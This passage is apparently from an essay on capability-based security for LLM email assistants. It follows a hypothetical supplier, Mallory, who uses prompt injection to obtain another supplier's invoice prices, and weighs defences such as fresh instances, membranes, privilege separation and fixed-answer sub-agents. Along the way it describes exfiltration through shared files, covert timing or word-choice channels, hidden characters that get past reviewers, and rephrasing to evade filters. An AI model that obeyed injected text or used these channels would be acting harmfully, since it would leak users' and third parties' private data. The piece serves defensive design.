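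A new instance starts fresh only if the code that starts it leaves out earlier context. *When Child Inherits* (2026) shows that when one agent starts others and gives each a full copy of its context, one injection reaches every descendant. An agent that gets only a part of the context, without the injected text, is unaffected. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) describes a safer arrangement, in which each specialist agent begins with a single message from a coordinator. But a coordinator that is itself a model and has read the emails can paste one supplier's prices into another's message, which is why the loop above is ordinary code.

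In LACUNA, a system by Zhao and colleagues, a programmer can limit what a sub-agent sees by placing it inside a top-level function. The sub-agent then sees the function's parameters and the file's other top-level definitions, but none of the variables of the function's caller, so the function's signature shows most of what the sub-agent receives. A programmer who keeps the inbox in a global variable would still expose all 20 emails.

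Tools can also reconnect the instances. If `file` returned a list of the folder's contents, Mallory's instance could see who else had sent an invoice, so `file` returns nothing. Covert channels remain, such as the time the assistant takes to answer.

A feature the user asks for is the most likely way to undo the separation. Suppose the user wants a summary of the morning's invoices, and each instance adds its supplier's name and total to a shared file. If the instances can also read the file, perhaps to spot duplicates, Mallory's instance can copy the earlier entries into its reply. If the company keeps the file, all 20 suppliers will already be listed when their next invoices arrive a month later, so Mallory's instance can copy the whole list.

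| Arrangement | Pairs open to an overt leak |
|---|---|
| One agent reads all 20 emails, then replies | 380 |
| One agent, with each reply handle closed before the next email opens | 190 |
| A fresh instance for each email | 0 |
| Fresh instances that share a readable file, first month | 190 |
| The same file in later months | 380 |
| Fresh instances that can only add to the file | 0 |

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests attacks on an email assistant with lasting memory. The tools that read the inbox let the attacker's text in, and the tools that send, reply and forward let private data out.

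The last row of the table uses a facet that can append to the file but not read it. Whoever reads the finished file is then at risk. If that is another model, it will read whatever Mallory got her instance to write there, so it shouldn't be able to write to suppliers. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tests this kind of separation. One agent reads the raw email but can't send anything, and a second can send but sees only a structured summary. One field of the summary is still free text, written by a model that has read the attacker's words. The design adds a filter for suspicious phrases, but in the experiments the filter only recorded what it caught and blocked nothing. David C warns against such filters because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

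A fixed set of answers is safer than a filter. In an example from *L3M* (2026), an agent handles bug reports that anyone can write. A program gives each report to a fresh sub-agent with no access to anything else, asks whether it describes a certain kind of fault, and turns the answer into "yes", "no" or "unclear". Only that word reaches the first agent, so each report can send it at most 1.6 bits, apart from timing. An invoice summary could consist of an amount, a date and a status from a short list. Mallory could still give a false amount, but she could already do that by sending a false invoice.

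### What the model has already read

Suppose the host puts the whole inbox behind a membrane and closes it after a single agent has dealt with Harbour Paper. The handles stop working, but Harbour Paper's prices are still in the model's context. Membranes pass text through unwrapped, which matters little for a widget that works mostly with live objects. But a model receives only text, so closing the membrane takes back nothing the model has read.

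The host can remove information from a model's context, which a web page cannot do to a widget, because the host sends the context again in every round and can leave something out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that a customer-service agent drop the customer's message after turning it into a database query. The host would also have to remove everything the model wrote after reading the text, since any of it may repeat the prices. Ending the instance is simpler and removes both the text and the model's later output.

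The host could instead keep the text out of the main model's context from the start. Simon Willison's 2023 dual LLM pattern uses one model that calls tools and a second, without tools, that reads untrusted text. The first model gets only a name for the second model's answer, such as `$VAR1`, and ordinary software inserts the real text when a tool runs. The name is close to a wrapped reference, and the host can revoke it by erasing the text it refers to. The pattern alone doesn't solve the invoice problem, because if the second model reads all 20 emails before drafting Mallory's reply, it can put Harbour Paper's prices into a draft that the first model sends without seeing.

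### Why a model cannot be the trusted intermediary

Suppose the company's outside accountant is allowed to see the total of each invoice but not the supplier's bank details. The company could write a filtering forwarder that reads the amount from a fixed field and passes on only that number, or it could ask the assistant to send only the totals. The two might behave identically in ordinary use.

Miller argues that we can rely on the forwarder because an object reacts to a message only according to its code. Someone can read that code and see that no message makes it send bank details. The model's weights are also fixed while it works, but they only determine how it continues a text, and the suppliers write part of that text. Nobody can read a rule such as "never include bank details" from the weights. The company can write that rule into the assistant's instructions, but there it is just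 more text beside an email that says the accountant needs the bank details this month. That is why David C thinks an ordinary confused deputy can be repaired and a language model can't.

Miller's rules already cover objects whose code nobody understands. A careful programmer assumes that such an object will do anything its references allow, and relies only on objects whose behaviour is known. A language model is the first kind of object, so it can safely hold capabilities as long as nobody's security depends on how it uses them.

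| Pattern | With a model as the holder | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Unforgeable reference | Holds | The host keeps the table, and no credential enters the context |
| Facets, caretakers and spending limits | Hold | Ordinary code outside the model enforces them |
| Confinement | Holds for overt channels | Each instance starts fresh and can't read what another wrote |
| Membrane | Holds for handles, fails for text | The host can end an instance, but can't recall text that has left it |
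| Trusted intermediary | Fails | Anyone who writes part of the input can change what the model does |

### Other ways to see the model

Pirch and colleagues compare the model to a user of an operating system. Users fall for phishing and install malicious programs, and the system should stay secure anyway, so the agent's runtime should enforce its rules as a kernel does. The comparison leads to much the same advice about where to put the checks, but it helps less with Mallory, because an operating system lets users combine anything they are allowed to read. Someone with access to two invoices can paste one into an email about the other, and the kernel won't block it.

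Pirch and colleagues suggest running each add-on in a fresh context, as an operating system gives each program its own memory. None of the four agents they studied did this. Fresh contexts would protect the suppliers only if the host also started a new one for each email, since one invoice add-on might handle all 20 emails.

David C reports a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Mallory may not read Harbour Paper's invoice, so an agent that has read her email may not either. This again requires one instance per supplier. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid the agent from filing anything, because Mallory has no access to the company's folder. But the `file` handle saves only the attachment she sent, so it gives her nothing she couldn't get by sending an invoice to a human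 clerk.

Better training may not make models dependable enough to keep suppliers' data apart. The refusals in *ClawSafety* show that models already resist crude attacks, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees while they rely on the current kind of language model. A company may still decide that a rare leak of paper prices is tolerable, as it does when it trusts a clerk, but it has to judge the risk again for medical records.

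The strongest qualification comes from systems in which the model writes a program. If the model writes a loop over the 20 emails before it has read any of them, Mallory can't change the loop. The program follows its code, so it can act as an intermediary even though the model can't. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this suits email assistants well, because the sequence of actions rarely needs to depend on what the emails contain. The text of each reply does depend on the email, so the program has to give each email to a separate model call. Odersky and colleagues accept that injected text may influence an agent, and rely on TACIT's compiler to keep that influence within the capabilities the agent holds.

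### Approvals and unforeseen needs

The company could have an employee approve every reply. Reviewing twenty replies takes a few minutes at a desk, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that it is much harder through a voice assistant. Even an attentive reviewer may miss data a model has hidden in non-printing characters. The `reply` handle could remove those characters, but a model can also encode information in its choice of ordinary words. Pirch and colleagues expect malicious add-ons to exploit users who grant too much access out of fatigue.

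Fresh instances make approvals rarer but don't remove the need for them. Suppose supplier 9 writes that the price is "as on the invoice from our sister company", which is supplier 12. The instance for email 9 can't check this, but it could ask the host for email 12, and the host could ask the user. Approval would open one of the 380 pairs, and the host can tell the user that supplier 9 might learn what is in supplier 12's invoice. The user can judge that more easily than a general request to read the inbox, although the request may still result from a false claim in email 9.

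Nobody could have listed that grant in advance. Zheng and colleagues note that an agent's permissions, unlike those of a conventional program, can't be declared before it runs, because they depend on the task. Some tasks need a new grant at almost every step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a request to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants, based on the user's recent mail. The assistant can do this only by reading other people's messages and writing to the sender, the same combination that let Mallory obtain Harbour Paper's prices. No set of handles can separate the disclosures the user would approve from the ones the user wouldn't. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.
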